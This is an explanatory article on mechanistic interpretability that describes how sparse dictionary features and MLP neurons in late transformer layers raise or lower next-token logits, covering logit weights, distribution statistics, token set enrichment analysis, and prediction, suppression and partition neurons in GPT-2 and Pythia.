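# Late-layer dictionary features that promote or suppress next tokens

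## From internal features to next-token probabilities

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next token, or piece of text. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the effort to reverse-engineer the computations inside trained neural networks, often study a model by splitting its internal activity into many parts called features. They find these features with a sparse dictionary, a learned set of directions of which only a few are active at once. Many features in the later layers, while active, raise or lower the probability of some set of next tokens, such as years, closing brackets or words without a leading space.

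### From tokens to probabilities

Text enters a model as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard account of how a transformer, the usual architecture, processes these tokens. The model first replaces each token with a vector of d numbers, taken from an embedding matrix W_E that has one row per vocabulary token. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, each with an attention block and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Each block computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it.

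Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. At any depth, it is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all the blocks so far. In their terms, a block "reads" from the stream by taking dot products between the stream and some fixed vectors, and "writes" to it by adding a vector. The stream itself does no processing, so whatever a block adds stays there unless a later block adds something that cancels it.

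Attention blocks move information between positions. At each token, attention computes weights over that token and the ones before it, then adds a weighted, transformed sum of their vectors to the current token's vector. The MLP blocks process each position separately.

After the last layer the model normalises the stream. The older method, LayerNorm, subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation and applies a learned scale and shift; RMSNorm, which models such as Llama 2 use, skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. The unembedding matrix W_U, with one column per vocabulary token, then turns the vector into scores. The score of token w, its logit, is the dot product of the normalised stream with column w. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

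P(w) = exp(logit of w) / sum over all tokens v of exp(logit of v)

Only differences between logits affect the probabilities, so adding the same number to every logit leaves them unchanged. Adding 1 to a single logit multiplies that token's odds against every other token by e, about 2.7, and adding 2 multiplies them by about 7.4. A model can therefore make a token more likely either by raising its logit or by lowering the logits of other tokens.

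Since the residual stream is a sum and the unembedding is linear, the logits are a sum too. Ferrando and colleagues give one term for the embedding, one for each attention head and one for each MLP, each multiplied by W_U. Each term measures how much that component contributed to each token's logit. Their formula leaves out the final normalisation, whose divisor depends on the whole vector. For a given input, one can hold the divisor fixed so that the terms add up properly. But the same written vector will move the logits less when the rest of the stream is large.

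The simplest term goes directly from the embedding to the unembedding, skipping every layer. A model with only this term would have to predict the next token from the current one alone. Elhage and colleagues point out that the best it could do is learn which tokens tend to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". The unembedding is therefore not the inverse of the embedding, despite its name.

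Some models have tied embeddings, meaning they use one matrix for both embedding and unembedding, with W_U the transpose of W_E. In *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026) list GPT-2, Gemma and the smaller Qwen3 models as tied, and OLMo 2, DeepSeek-V3 and the larger Qwen3 models as untied. The larger Llama 3 models are untied, but *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) lists Llama-3.2 among the smaller models with tied embeddings. In a tied model, the vector that marks "1998" as the current token at the bottom of the network is also the direction that raises the logit of "1998" at the top. This makes it harder to tell from a direction alone whether it represents the current token or promotes that token as the next one.

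### Neurons, and why they are an awkward unit

An MLP layer is a collection of neurons, and each neuron has two vectors of weights. Leaving out bias terms, a neuron with input weights w_in and output weights w_out does this:

activation = g(x · w_in), contribution to the stream = activation × w_out

Here x is the stream as the layer receives it, and g is a simple nonlinear function such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. The input weights detect a pattern. The output weights determine what the neuron writes when that pattern is present, and only the amount varies. The layer's output is the sum over all its neurons.

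Multiplying a neuron's output weights by the unembedding matrix shows which tokens the neuron promotes or suppresses. Researchers used this method to find prediction and suppression neurons before they turned to dictionary features.

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A likely reason, which the paper calls superposition, is that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons. This works tolerably well as long as few features are present at once.

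Superposition may not be the only reason neurons respond to unrelated situations. Bricken and colleagues give an example in which a mixed neuron lowers the loss. The network has one neuron, which is either on or off, and there are four equally common situations, A, B, C and D, each followed by its own token. If the neuron comes on only in A, the network predicts that token perfectly but otherwise divides its probability equally among three tokens. Its average loss (the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual next token) is ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If the neuron comes on in both A and B, the network always divides its probability equally between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.7. Training for next-token prediction therefore favors the neuron that is harder to interpret. Bricken and colleagues concluded that building a model with sparser neurons would not solve the problem,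 and that it was better to decompose the activations of an unmodified model after training.

### Sparse autoencoders

The most common tool for this is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that people train on the activations of a finished language model, whose own weights stay frozen. It takes an activation vector x, turns it into a much longer vector z of feature activations, and builds an approximation x′ of the original from z:

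z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x′ = W_dec z + b_dec

Feature i consists of row i of the encoder matrix W_enc and column i of the decoder matrix W_dec. The dot product of x with the encoder vector, plus a bias, determines whether the feature is active and how strongly. The decoder then sums the decoder vectors of the active features, each multiplied by its activation. The function σ makes all activations nonnegative and most of them exactly zero. In early SAEs it was ReLU. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes two later choices: TopK, which keeps only the K largest activations, and JumpReLU, which zeroes everything below a threshold learned separately for each feature.

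A typical training loss has two parts:

loss = ‖x − x′‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second, the sum of the feature activations, penalises using many features or large activations. The constant λ sets the trade-off between the two, and it has no correct value. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) explains that a high λ loses information and a low one gives features that are harder to interpret. McDougall and colleagues penalise the number of active features directly.

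The dictionary is designed to have more features than the space it describes has dimensions. The one Bricken and colleagues studied most closely has 4,096 features for a layer of 512 neurons. Gemma Scope 2, a public collection for Google's Gemma 3 models, has dictionaries of roughly 16,000 to a million features, with between 10 and 150 active on a typical token. Recovering thousands of feature values from a few hundred numbers is generally impossible, but it becomes feasible here only because nearly all of the feature values are zero.

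A feature's encoder and decoder vectors can point in different directions. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, argue for treating a feature as the pair, because the encoder vector reads from the residual stream, the decoder vector writes into it, and either may be interpretable without the other. The SAE is not part of the model, so "writes" here means that the feature accounts for a share of the activation equal to its decoder vector times its current strength. If a researcher subtracts that share during a forward pass, the model continues as though the feature had been inactive.

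These units may or may not be the ones the model itself uses. Bricken and colleagues take no position on whether models are fundamentally composed of features, and McDougall and colleagues call the learned units "latents" to avoid prejudging the question. "Feature" is the more common word for both the learned units and the model's own.

### What a dictionary decomposes

What a feature's output means depends on where in the layer the dictionary is applied. An SAE on the residual stream decomposes the sum of the embedding and everything the blocks have added up to that point. If one of its features points towards year tokens, the current layer may have written that direction, or a much earlier layer may have written it and no later layer removed it. An SAE on an MLP's output decomposes only what that layer adds, so its features show the layer's own contribution to the prediction. An SAE on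 attention output does the same for attention.

A transcoder decomposes the layer's computation. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, use the same encoder and decoder equations as for an SAE but train the transcoder to reproduce the MLP's output from its input x. The first term of the loss becomes ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖², where TC(x) is the transcoder's output. Like a neuron, each transcoder feature has one vector that reads from the layer's input and another that writes to its output, but there are many more features than neurons, and far fewer are active at once. An SAE on the MLP output is applied after the layer's computation, so its encoder vectors do not show what in the input led to that output.

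McDougall and colleagues train their transcoders both with and without a skip connection, a learned linear map directly from input to output. The skip connection models the roughly linear part of the layer's behaviour, and the features model the rest. Any effect the skip connection has on the logits is therefore not attributed to a feature. They also train cross-layer transcoders, which model the MLPs of all layers jointly, to capture features spread over several layers.

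To read tokens off a feature, the unembedding must be applied to a vector in the residual stream, and some decoder vectors have to be mapped there first. Bricken and colleagues trained their SAE on neuron activations inside the MLP, so each decoder vector is a pattern over neurons and must first be multiplied by the MLP's output weights. The attention dictionaries in Gemma Scope 2 need a similar step because they sit before the attention block's last linear map.

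### When a feature is active, and what it changes

We can describe a feature by the contexts in which it is active and by what it changes when it is active. For example, suppose a model's vocabulary has a single token for each recent year, and the decoder vector of a late-layer feature has a dot product of 0.4 with the unembedding column of every year token and about zero with all the others. Ignoring the final normalisation, the feature adds 2 to the logit of each year when it is active at strength 5, which multiplies the odds of any year against any non-year token by about 7.4. It doesn't change the odds of "1998" against "2004", so some other part of the model has to determine which year is more likely.

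This feature might be active in contexts such as "the company was founded in", "we met in the summer of" and the copyright line at the foot of a web page. These have little in common except that a year is likely to come next. A reader might take a while to notice this from the texts alone, but would see it immediately from the list of tokens the feature promotes.

Shu and colleagues call the two approaches input-based and output-based explanation, and illustrate both with a real feature. A text that strongly activates the feature is about starch, cooking pits and ovens. The tokens the feature promotes most are forms of "food", together with "consumer" and "product". Both approaches link the feature to food, but the promoted tokens also suggest commerce, which the passage about starch does not. The tokens the feature suppresses most are unrelated words from several European languages, and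 probably mean nothing.

Bricken and colleagues want a good decomposition to pass on both counts: people should be able to interpret when a feature is active and what its downstream effects are, and the two interpretations should be consistent. They also note that the second serves as a check on the first. The training loss rewards a faithful and sparse reconstruction of activations and makes no use of what the features do to the model's output. If a feature nonetheless turns out to raise a tidy set of tokens, the training did not ask for it. (This holds for ordinary dictionaries. McDougall and colleagues fine-tuned a few of theirs to preserve the model's predictions as well, and there the argument is weaker.)

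The sum for the year feature covers only the direct route from the decoder vector to the logits. Every later layer also takes the feature's output as input. Liu and Deng point out that a feature can change which earlier positions the next attention layer attends to, even when the feature's decoder vector doesn't align with any recognisable token. A feature in the last layer has only the direct route, because only the normalisation and the unembedding come after it.

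## Measuring which tokens a feature raises or lowers

Researchers can work out a feature's direct effect on the next token from the weights alone, without running the model on any text.

### The logit weights

Write d for the feature's decoder vector and u_w for the column of the unembedding matrix that belongs to token w. The feature's logit weight on w is their dot product:

ℓ(w) = d · u_w

Repeating this for the whole vocabulary gives one number per token, or 50,257 numbers for GPT-2. The method is a variant of the logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. The original logit lens multiplies the whole residual stream at some layer by the unembedding, skipping the remaining layers. Using the feature's own vector instead avoids two problems described in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025). With the whole stream,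 a researcher would have to find texts that activate the feature, and would then have trouble separating its effect from everything else in the stream.

Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing dictionary features, lists the tokens with the highest and lowest logit weights for each feature. *SCOPE* (2025), which uses these lists, describes the weight as the change in a token's logit when the feature is active. That is exact only if the activation is 1 and the final normalisation leaves the scale of the stream alone. More generally, let the stream after the last layer be r + z d, where z is the feature's activation and r is everything else, and let s be the number by which the normalisation divides. Leaving out the normalisation's other steps, the logit of w is:

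(r + z d) · u_w / s = r · u_w / s + z ℓ(w) / s

The feature therefore adds z ℓ(w) / s to the logit. If s is 1, the activation is 5 and the weight is 0.4, the feature adds 2. If the other logits don't change, this multiplies the token's odds by about 7.4, which raises a token from a probability of 5% (odds of about 0.053) to about 28% (odds of about 0.39). The same increase would take a token from 50% to 88%, but a token at 0.1% would only reach 0.7%. If s were 4, the feature would add 0.5 to the logit, and the 5% token would rise to just 8%.

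Holding s fixed is a good approximation as long as the feature's own contribution is a small part of the stream.

### Promotion and suppression are relative

With s = 1, the new probability of a token is its old probability P(w) times a multiplier, divided by the average multiplier:

new P(w) = P(w) exp(z ℓ(w)) / sum over all tokens v of P(v) exp(z ℓ(v))

A token gains probability only if its multiplier is above this average, in which likely tokens count for more, so a token with a positive weight can still lose probability. Suppose a token with weight 0.1 has a probability of 5%, a group of tokens with weight 0.4 shares 90%, and the rest of the vocabulary has weight 0. At activation 5, the first token's logit rises by 0.5, but its probability falls to 1.2% because the logit of each token in the group rises by 2.

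Softmax ignores a constant added to every logit, so a feature with weight 0.4 on year tokens and 0 elsewhere has exactly the same effect as one with weight 0 on year tokens and −0.4 elsewhere. The zero point is therefore a convention. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley et al., 2024) subtracts the average unembedding column from every column, so that each neuron's logit weights average zero over the vocabulary. A positive weight then means "above the vocabulary average". This average counts every token equally, however rarely it occurs.

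Because the zero point is arbitrary, it makes more sense to look at how the weights are spread. If most tokens have similar weights and a small group has much higher weights, the feature promotes that group, and if the group's weights are much lower, the feature suppresses it.

### Standard deviation, skewness and kurtosis

Three statistics capture most of this. With μ as the mean of the weights over the vocabulary, they are:

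standard deviation σ = square root of the mean of (ℓ − μ)²

skewness = mean of (ℓ − μ)³, divided by σ³

kurtosis = mean of (ℓ − μ)⁴, divided by σ⁴

The standard deviation measures how spread out the weights are. Skewness is positive when the long tail is on the high side and negative when it is on the low side. Kurtosis measures how much of the spread comes from a few extreme values, and a normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. Adding a constant to every weight changes none of the three. Multiplying every weight by a positive number changes only the standard deviation.

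Take an invented vocabulary of 20 tokens, of which ten begin with a space and two are years.

| Pattern | Logit weights | Standard deviation | Skewness | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 0.4 on the two years, 0 on the other 18 | 0.12 | 2.7 | 8.1 |
| Suppression | −0.4 on the two years, 0 on the other 18 | 0.12 | −2.7 | 8.1 |
| Partition | 0.2 on tokens with a leading space, −0.2 on the rest | 0.20 | 0 | 1.0 |

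Gurnee and colleagues use the same signatures to sort neurons: high kurtosis with positive skewness for prediction, high kurtosis with negative skewness for suppression, and high variance for partition. *Understanding SAE Features with the Logit Lens* (Bloom and Lin, 2024) applies the method to dictionary features, with somewhat different categories. Its suppression features have negative skewness and low kurtosis, and Bloom and Lin doubt that a clear boundary separates them from partition features. They also put features with very high kurtosis and a small standard deviation, which promote a few specific tokens, in a separate class, though Gurnee and colleagues would count these as prediction. Bloom and Lin give no exact thresholds for their classes, so the number of suppression features found depends a good deal on the definition and thresholds a researcher uses.

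Partition features can also be asymmetric. About 66% of GPT-2's tokens begin with a space, so a feature that cleanly separates these from the rest of the vocabulary has a skewness of 0.67 if it raises the tokens without a leading space and −0.67 if it raises those with one. This may be why Bloom and Lin describe their partition features as skewed to the right.

In a real model, the weights of unrelated tokens are not all zero. Bloom and Lin found that the distribution usually looks roughly normal, with some outliers. This background can hide a small set of promoted tokens. Suppose the background weights in GPT-2's vocabulary are normal with a standard deviation of 0.05, and a feature raises 100 tokens by 0.4. The kurtosis is then about 9 and the skewness 0.85, which is easy to detect. If the feature raises only ten tokens by 0.4, the kurtosis is 3.8 and the skewness 0.1, close to the normal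 distribution's values of 3 and 0. Yet those ten tokens would be at or very near the top of the feature's list, where a reader would see them immediately.

### Choices that change the numbers

Some researchers use the raw dot product d · u_w, and others use the cosine similarity, which divides the dot product by the lengths of both vectors. The raw product measures the effect on the logit, so it is the right measure for predicting what the feature does. But a token with a long unembedding column tends to have extreme raw weights for many features. For a decoder vector of length 1, if token A has a column of length 1 and a cosine of 0.3, and token B has a column of length 2 and a cosine of 0.2, their raw weights are 0.3 and 0.4, so B ranks first by raw product even though A ranks first by cosine.

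The length of the decoder vector matters only for comparisons between features. Doubling the vector and halving the activation leaves the feature's output unchanged but doubles every raw weight, and so doubles their standard deviation. Standard deviations can be compared across features only if the dictionary gives all decoder vectors the same length, or if the researcher divides each standard deviation by the vector's length. Gurnee and colleagues plot raw products when they show what an individual neuron does, and cosines when they compare neurons across layers.

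The final normalisation multiplies each dimension of the stream by a learned scale that is the same for every input. Researchers can fold this scale into the unembedding beforehand, and there is little reason not to, since omitting it can change which tokens rank first. The divisor s varies between inputs, but it rescales all of a feature's weights by the same factor, so it does not change their order.

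Liu and Deng apply the whole normalisation to the decoder vector on its own:

ℓ = FinalNorm(d) W_U

Applying RMSNorm directly to a decoder vector d divides it by its own root mean square, whereas the model would divide it by the root mean square of the full residual stream. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, this makes a decoder vector of length 1 64 times longer before the learned scale applies. This factor doesn't affect the ranking of tokens, the skewness or the kurtosis, but it does change the absolute size of the weights, so multiplying a weight by the feature's activation doesn't give its contribution in logits. Liu and Deng acknowledge that this is an approximation and found that it preserves the ordering of features, with mean rank correlations between 0.88 and 0.99, but they tested this on attention scores, not logit weights.

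The result also depends on which vector is multiplied by which matrix. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, tried all four pairings of encoder or decoder vector with embedding or unembedding matrix, and chose decoder with unembedding. They compared the pairings by how well the resulting descriptions did on a metric for the feature's inputs, which is an odd test for a measure of output. The better argument for this pairing is that the feature writes its decoder vector to the residual stream, which the unembedding matrix then turns into logits.

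### Token set enrichment analysis

Skewness and kurtosis can show that a feature singles out some group of tokens, but not which group. To identify the group, Bloom and Lin borrowed a test from genetics called gene set enrichment analysis. *Microarray-based gene set analysis* traces the test to Mootha and colleagues, who looked for groups of genes that behave differently in people with diabetes. Bloom and Lin replace the genes with tokens and rank them by logit weight.

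1. Choose the sets of tokens to test, such as all tokens that consist of digits.
2. Rank the whole vocabulary by the feature's logit weights, highest first.
3. Go down the ranking with a running sum that starts at zero. For each token in the set, add 1/m, where m is the size of the set. For each token outside it, subtract 1/(N − m), where N is the size of the vocabulary. The sum always ends at zero.
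4. Find the point where the sum is farthest from zero. Its value there, with its sign, is the enrichment score.
5. Repeat this for every feature and every set, then inspect the highest scores by plotting the weights of members and non-members separately.

In the invented vocabulary, the prediction feature ranks the two years first. The sum rises to 1 after two tokens and then falls by 1/18 at each step, so the score is 1. The suppression feature ranks the years last, so the sum falls to −1 before reaching them, and the score is −1. If a feature ranked one year first and the other eleventh, the sum would rise to 0.5, fall to zero by the tenth token, and rise to 0.5 again, for a score of 0.5. *A general modular framework for gene set enrichment analysis* describes a weighted version in which members with larger scores have more weight, so members in the middle of the ranking contribute little.

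A score of 0.5 means little without a comparison. If the set has only two tokens, each step up is 0.5, so the sum must reach at least 0.25 from zero wherever the tokens are. The sum for a large set scattered at random stays much closer to zero. Geneticists therefore compute a p-value by comparing the score with scores from random reshufflings, and they correct for the number of tests. Bloom and Lin acknowledged that they did neither, since they were using the scores to find features worth looking at. In one analysis, they tested five sets on 5,000 features. At the usual 5% level, about 1,250 of those 25,000 tests would count as significant by chance alone.

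Even with p-values, reshuffling the tokens would be too easy a test to pass, because tokens of the same kind, such as words in capitals, tend to have similar unembedding columns. Any vector that points slightly towards what these columns share, even a random one, will rank the whole set high. Comparing a feature's score with those of random vectors would be a stricter test. The same effect may explain Bloom and Lin's finding that some sets scored higher than others across features in general.

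The larger limitation is that the test can only find sets someone has thought of. Bloom and Lin took some of theirs from spelling patterns, ranging from 33,135 tokens that begin with a space to 529 punctuation tokens. They took others from an automatic part-of-speech tagger, which works on words in sentences and makes mistakes on isolated tokens, such as labelling " Viking", "Ring" and "String" as verbs ending in "-ing". Sets can also overlap. Many past-tense verbs are also past participles, so a feature that promotes one set will score well on both, and only verbs whose two forms differ, such as " began" and " begun", can distinguish the sets.

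*Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) offers a possible way to avoid choosing token sets by hand. It trains a sparse autoencoder on the unembedding to decompose each token's vector into the average vector, a few learned "readout features" and an error. A dictionary feature's logit weight on a token then splits into a constant that doesn't affect the softmax, one term for each readout feature in the token's decomposition, and a remainder. Groups of tokens that share a readout feature could replace the hand-made sets, but someone would still have to work out what each group has in common, and a large remainder would make the split less useful.

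### Coherence of the top tokens

Liu and Deng measure whether a feature's most promoted tokens resemble one another, so they don't need preset token sets. They started with 23 candidate measures and kept three that correlate only moderately.

The edit similarity of the top 10 tokens measures how similarly they are spelled. The Levenshtein distance between two strings is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one into the other. For each of the 45 pairs of tokens, Liu and Deng divide this distance by the length of the longer token and subtract the result from 1, then average over all pairs. For example, "http" and "https" have a distance of 1 and a similarity of 0.8. "Red" and "blue" have a similarity of 0, and "http" and "HTTP" do too if capitals count as different characters.

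The embedding similarity of the top 10 tokens is the average cosine similarity between their embedding vectors, over the same 45 pairs. It can detect related tokens that are spelled differently, such as synonyms and translations. In a model with tied embeddings, this measure is partly circular. The top 10 tokens are the ones whose vectors have the largest dot products with a single direction, so their vectors will be somewhat similar even if that direction means nothing.

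The entropy of the top 100 tokens measures how far a few of them stand out from the others. Liu and Deng apply softmax to the 100 highest weights and compute:

H = −(sum over the 100 tokens of p log p)

H is close to 0 if one token takes nearly all the probability, and it reaches its maximum of ln 100, about 4.6, if all the weights are equal. It also depends heavily on the size of the weights. If one token leads 99 equal others by 0.1, the entropy is almost at its maximum, but if the lead is 64 times larger, the entropy drops to about 1.1. Liu and Deng's normalisation of the decoder vector therefore matters. Without it, they report, the entropies of the features in one layer of Gemma-2-9B bunch up near the maximum.

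None of the three measures has a natural cut-off, so Liu and Deng use each measure's median at a layer two-thirds of the way through the model as the cut-off for every layer. They call a feature "semantic" if it passes all three. For Gemma-2-9B, this requires an edit similarity above 0.19, an embedding similarity above 0.33 and an entropy below 0.55. For Llama-3.1-8B, the entropy only has to be below 2.91. An entropy of 0.55 corresponds to an even split between fewer than two tokens, and 2.91 to one between about 18, so "semantic" is a much narrower category in Gemma than in Llama.

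Features that promote one word and its variants do better on the entropy measure than features that promote a broad class. A feature that raises 150 year tokens by exactly the same amount has a clear effect on a coherent set, but it still fails because its top 100 weights are all equal, which puts the entropy at its maximum.

All three measures use only the tokens with the highest weights, so they can miss suppression entirely. For example, a feature might lower every year token by 0.4 and give the rest of the vocabulary small random weights. Its ten highest tokens would then be random and would probably share neither spelling nor meaning. The year tokens would be at the bottom of the ranking, which none of the measures cover, although the negative skewness of the weights could reveal them. Running the same measures on −d would catch such a feature, because it reverses the ranking. Liu and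 Deng also apply the measures to the product of the encoder vector and the embedding matrix, but again use only the highest-scoring tokens.

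## Neurons that predict, suppress and partition tokens

Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, treated the output of an MLP layer as a sum of small updates to the next-token distribution, one from each neuron. In this view, each neuron has a fixed ranking of the vocabulary, given by its logit weights. (GPT-2's activation function, GELU, can dip slightly below zero, to about −0.17, and the ranking then weakly reverses.)

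### Promoting concepts in the vocabulary

To test whether these rankings are meaningful, Geva and colleagues sampled ten neurons from each layer of two models, the 12-layer GPT-2 and a 16-layer model of Wikipedia text. Graduate students read each neuron's 30 highest-ranked tokens and noted any pattern shared by at least four of the tokens. One list consisted of food and drink, such as "coffee", "soda" and "sushi", and another of relative pronouns. In GPT-2, 37% of the tokens fitted some pattern, compared with 16% for random vectors with the same mean and standard deviation as the real ones. In the Wikipedia model, the figures were 55% and 23%.

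The random vectors show how easily people find patterns in a list of 30 tokens. But the students had to spot patterns such as villages near European rivers without any context, so Geva and colleagues think they missed many real ones. Whole layers were harder to read than single neurons. When the students read the top tokens of a GPT-2 layer's summed output, only 12% fitted a pattern other than punctuation and very common words.

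Geva and colleagues got more direct evidence that the lists describe what neurons do by intervening on GPT-2. They picked ten neurons that promote words like "safe" and "thank", then fixed their activations at 3 while the model continued prompts that tend to produce toxic text. The share of toxic continuations fell from 58.5% to 30.8%, but the model's predictions became somewhat worse, with perplexity (lower is better) rising from 21.7 to 25.3.

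The claim that MLP layers work by promoting tokens comes from a separate experiment on a 24-layer GPT-2. Geva and colleagues took the ten neurons with the largest outputs in each layer and measured how much each added to a particular token's logit. When a layer moved the model's final prediction into first place, where it stayed, the mean contribution to that token was 1.3 and the largest was typically 8.5. When a layer displaced the leading token, the mean contribution to the displaced token was 0.1, and the extremes were nearly symmetric, at 4.0 and −3.6. Geva and colleagues concluded that tokens usually lose first place because neurons promote other tokens.

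This argument depends on the zero point, which is arbitrary in the raw dot products that Geva and colleagues used. If the same neurons added more to most other tokens, a token that received 0.1 still fell relative to those tokens.

Their results for individual layers also show more suppression than the title suggests. In the last two layers of GPT-2, some of the ten neurons strongly suppressed the leading token. Geva and colleagues traced the extreme scores to under 2% of the model's neurons, including a group in the upper layers that promotes rare tokens. But raising a large set of rare tokens has nearly the same effect on the probabilities as lowering the common ones, so some of these neurons may have been what later researchers call suppression or partition neurons. The students could not have noticed suppression either, because they saw only the top of each ranking.

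### A neuron for " an"

A model that writes one token at a time has to choose between " a" and " an" before it writes the word that follows. In GPT-2 Large, which has 36 layers, a single neuron strongly affects this choice.

When a prompt describes someone who picked a pear from a pear tree, then climbed an apple tree and picked something, GPT-2 Large gives " an" a probability of 64% as the next token. If the second tree is a lemon tree, it predicts " a" instead. Activation patching can locate the parts of the model responsible for this difference. The model runs on the lemon prompt, but with one component's activation replaced by its value from the apple prompt. Replacing the output of the MLP in layer 31 recovers 49% of the apple prompt's logit difference between " an" and " a". Replacing only neuron 892 in that layer recovers 50%.

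The neuron's output weights show whether it raises " an" or lowers " a". Patching doesn't, because both would change the difference in the same way. The congruence of a neuron with a token is the dot product of the neuron's output weights and the token's embedding, which is the logit weight in a model with tied embeddings, such as GPT-2. Neuron 892 has a far higher congruence with " an" than with nearly all other tokens. The few exceptions include variants such as " An".

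The relationship also holds on ordinary text. Over about 10 million tokens, the model's top prediction is " an" more often when the neuron is more active, and at the highest activations it always is. This measure misses cases where the neuron raises the probability of " an" without making it the top prediction. Such cases may be common, since the model ranks " an" first only about 1,500 times in that text, while the token occurs about 12,000 times.

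A neuron can have high congruence with a token even if its activation doesn't reliably predict when the model will choose that token. Neuron 1921 in layer 28, for example, has a high congruence with " though", but it also promotes " however", so its activation is a poor guide to whether the model predicts " though". The relationship is clearer when a neuron favours one token far above all others and no other neuron favours that token nearly as much. For each of the five neurons in GPT-2 Large that best meet both conditions, activation correlates strongly with the prediction of the neuron's token.

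### Prediction, suppression and partition neurons in GPT-2

Gurnee and colleagues searched systematically for such neurons in five versions of GPT2-medium, trained on the same data but from different random initial weights. Each version has 24 layers of 4,096 neurons, or 98,304 in total.

Gurnee and colleagues first asked which neurons recur across the five models. They correlated the activations of every neuron in one model with those of every neuron in the other four over 100 million tokens of text. For each neuron, they averaged its best correlation in each of the other models, then subtracted the average it would get if random mixtures of neurons replaced the other models' neurons. They call a neuron universal if it scored above 0.5, and only 1,253 did. Almost all the universal neurons in the later layers are prediction, suppression or partition neurons. Different training runs therefore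 seem to produce some of the same output neurons, though most neurons have no close counterpart in another run.

Gurnee and colleagues ran several hundred automated tests on these neurons' logit weights to find out which tokens they affect. One test, for example, checks whether a neuron's weights differ between tokens with digits and all other tokens. One prediction neuron raises the logits of integers between 1700 and 2050, which are mostly years, and leaves those of most other tokens roughly unchanged. A suppression neuron lowers the logits of tokens that contain an open parenthesis. A partition neuron raises the logits of tokens with a leading space and lowers those of tokens without one. Several neurons often affect the same set of tokens, and some neurons raise the logits of year tokens while others lower them.

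Gurnee and colleagues then calculated the kurtosis and skewness of the weights for every neuron in the five models, whether universal or not. Prediction neurons become increasingly common after about the middle of the network. At the very end, the mix shifts suddenly toward a much larger number of suppression neurons. The curves showing these changes are nearly identical across the five models.

GPT-2's tied embeddings could have caused this pattern, so Gurnee and colleagues repeated the analysis on five Pythia models, which have separate embedding and unembedding matrices and range from 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The results were largely the same, which makes tied embeddings an unlikely explanation, although all of these models are small by current standards.

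On this evidence, Gurnee and colleagues revised Geva and colleagues' claim to say that late MLP layers both promote and suppress sets of tokens. However, their statistics come from the weights, so a neuron that almost never activates counts as much as one that activates often. The number of suppression neurons in a layer therefore doesn't measure how much the layer suppresses tokens on typical text.

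### When suppression neurons are active

Gurnee and colleagues found that suppression neurons are active far more often when the next token belongs to the set they suppress than when it does not. For example, a neuron that lowers the logits of years is often active just before "1970".

Even so, the neuron can usually be suppressing tokens that don't come next. Suppose one token in 200 is a year, and the neuron is active before 60% of years and 0.5% of other tokens. It is then 120 times as likely to be active before a year as before any other token. But because years are rare, the next token is a year only 38% of the time when the neuron is active. These numbers are invented, but they fit Gurnee and colleagues' interpretation that suppression neurons are active when a token from the set is plausible but not certain.

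Gurnee and colleagues combine this with the finding that several neurons raise or lower the probability of the same set of tokens. They propose an ensemble hypothesis, in which each neuron imperfectly estimates whether the next token will be, for example, a year, and the sum of their effects is more accurate than any one of them. Suppression neurons would help by correcting the estimate downwards, which is useful if the rest of the model tends to make years too likely.

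Whether this works depends on how independent the errors are. If n estimates have errors with standard deviation σ, and any two errors have correlation ρ, the error of their average has standard deviation

σ × square root of (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

With nine neurons and independent errors, the combined error is a third of σ. If the correlation is 0.5, the combined error is about three quarters of σ, and adding more neurons cannot bring it below 0.71σ. The neurons in a layer all take the same residual stream as input, so their errors are likely to be somewhat correlated.

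Gurnee and colleagues measured the weights, the groups of neurons that affect the same tokens, and how often suppression neurons are active before the tokens they suppress. They did not measure the errors of individual neurons or remove neurons from a group to see whether predictions got worse. The idea that these groups act as ensembles is therefore a conjecture, and so is the idea that suppression neurons respond to uncertainty.

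A model might also have several neurons with similar roles for other reasons. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training, favours spreading a computation over many neurons. Dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, could make spare neurons useful, although in these models it acts on the MLP's output and not on individual neurons. Some neurons might be left over from an earlier stage of training, and others might overlap on common patterns but differ on rare ones. Gurnee and colleagues found very few neurons with almost identical weights, which they think supports either the last explanation or the ensemble explanation.

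### The last two stages of inference

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) proposed that a transformer processes text in four stages at different depths, and they included prediction and suppression neurons in this account. They studied GPT-2, Pythia and Microsoft Phi models with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

1. **Detokenization.** The first layers combine neighbouring tokens into words and names. In these layers, attention goes disproportionately to the five preceding tokens.
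2. **Feature engineering.** The layers up to about the midpoint build up information about the context. Applying the logit lens to the residual stream here shows little progress towards the final prediction.
3. **Prediction ensembling.** The model turns this information into candidates for the next token. Prediction neurons appear around the midpoint and are most common about 85% of the way through.
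4. **Residual sharpening.** The last layers adjust the distribution. They have the highest density of suppression neurons, which outnumber prediction neurons there.

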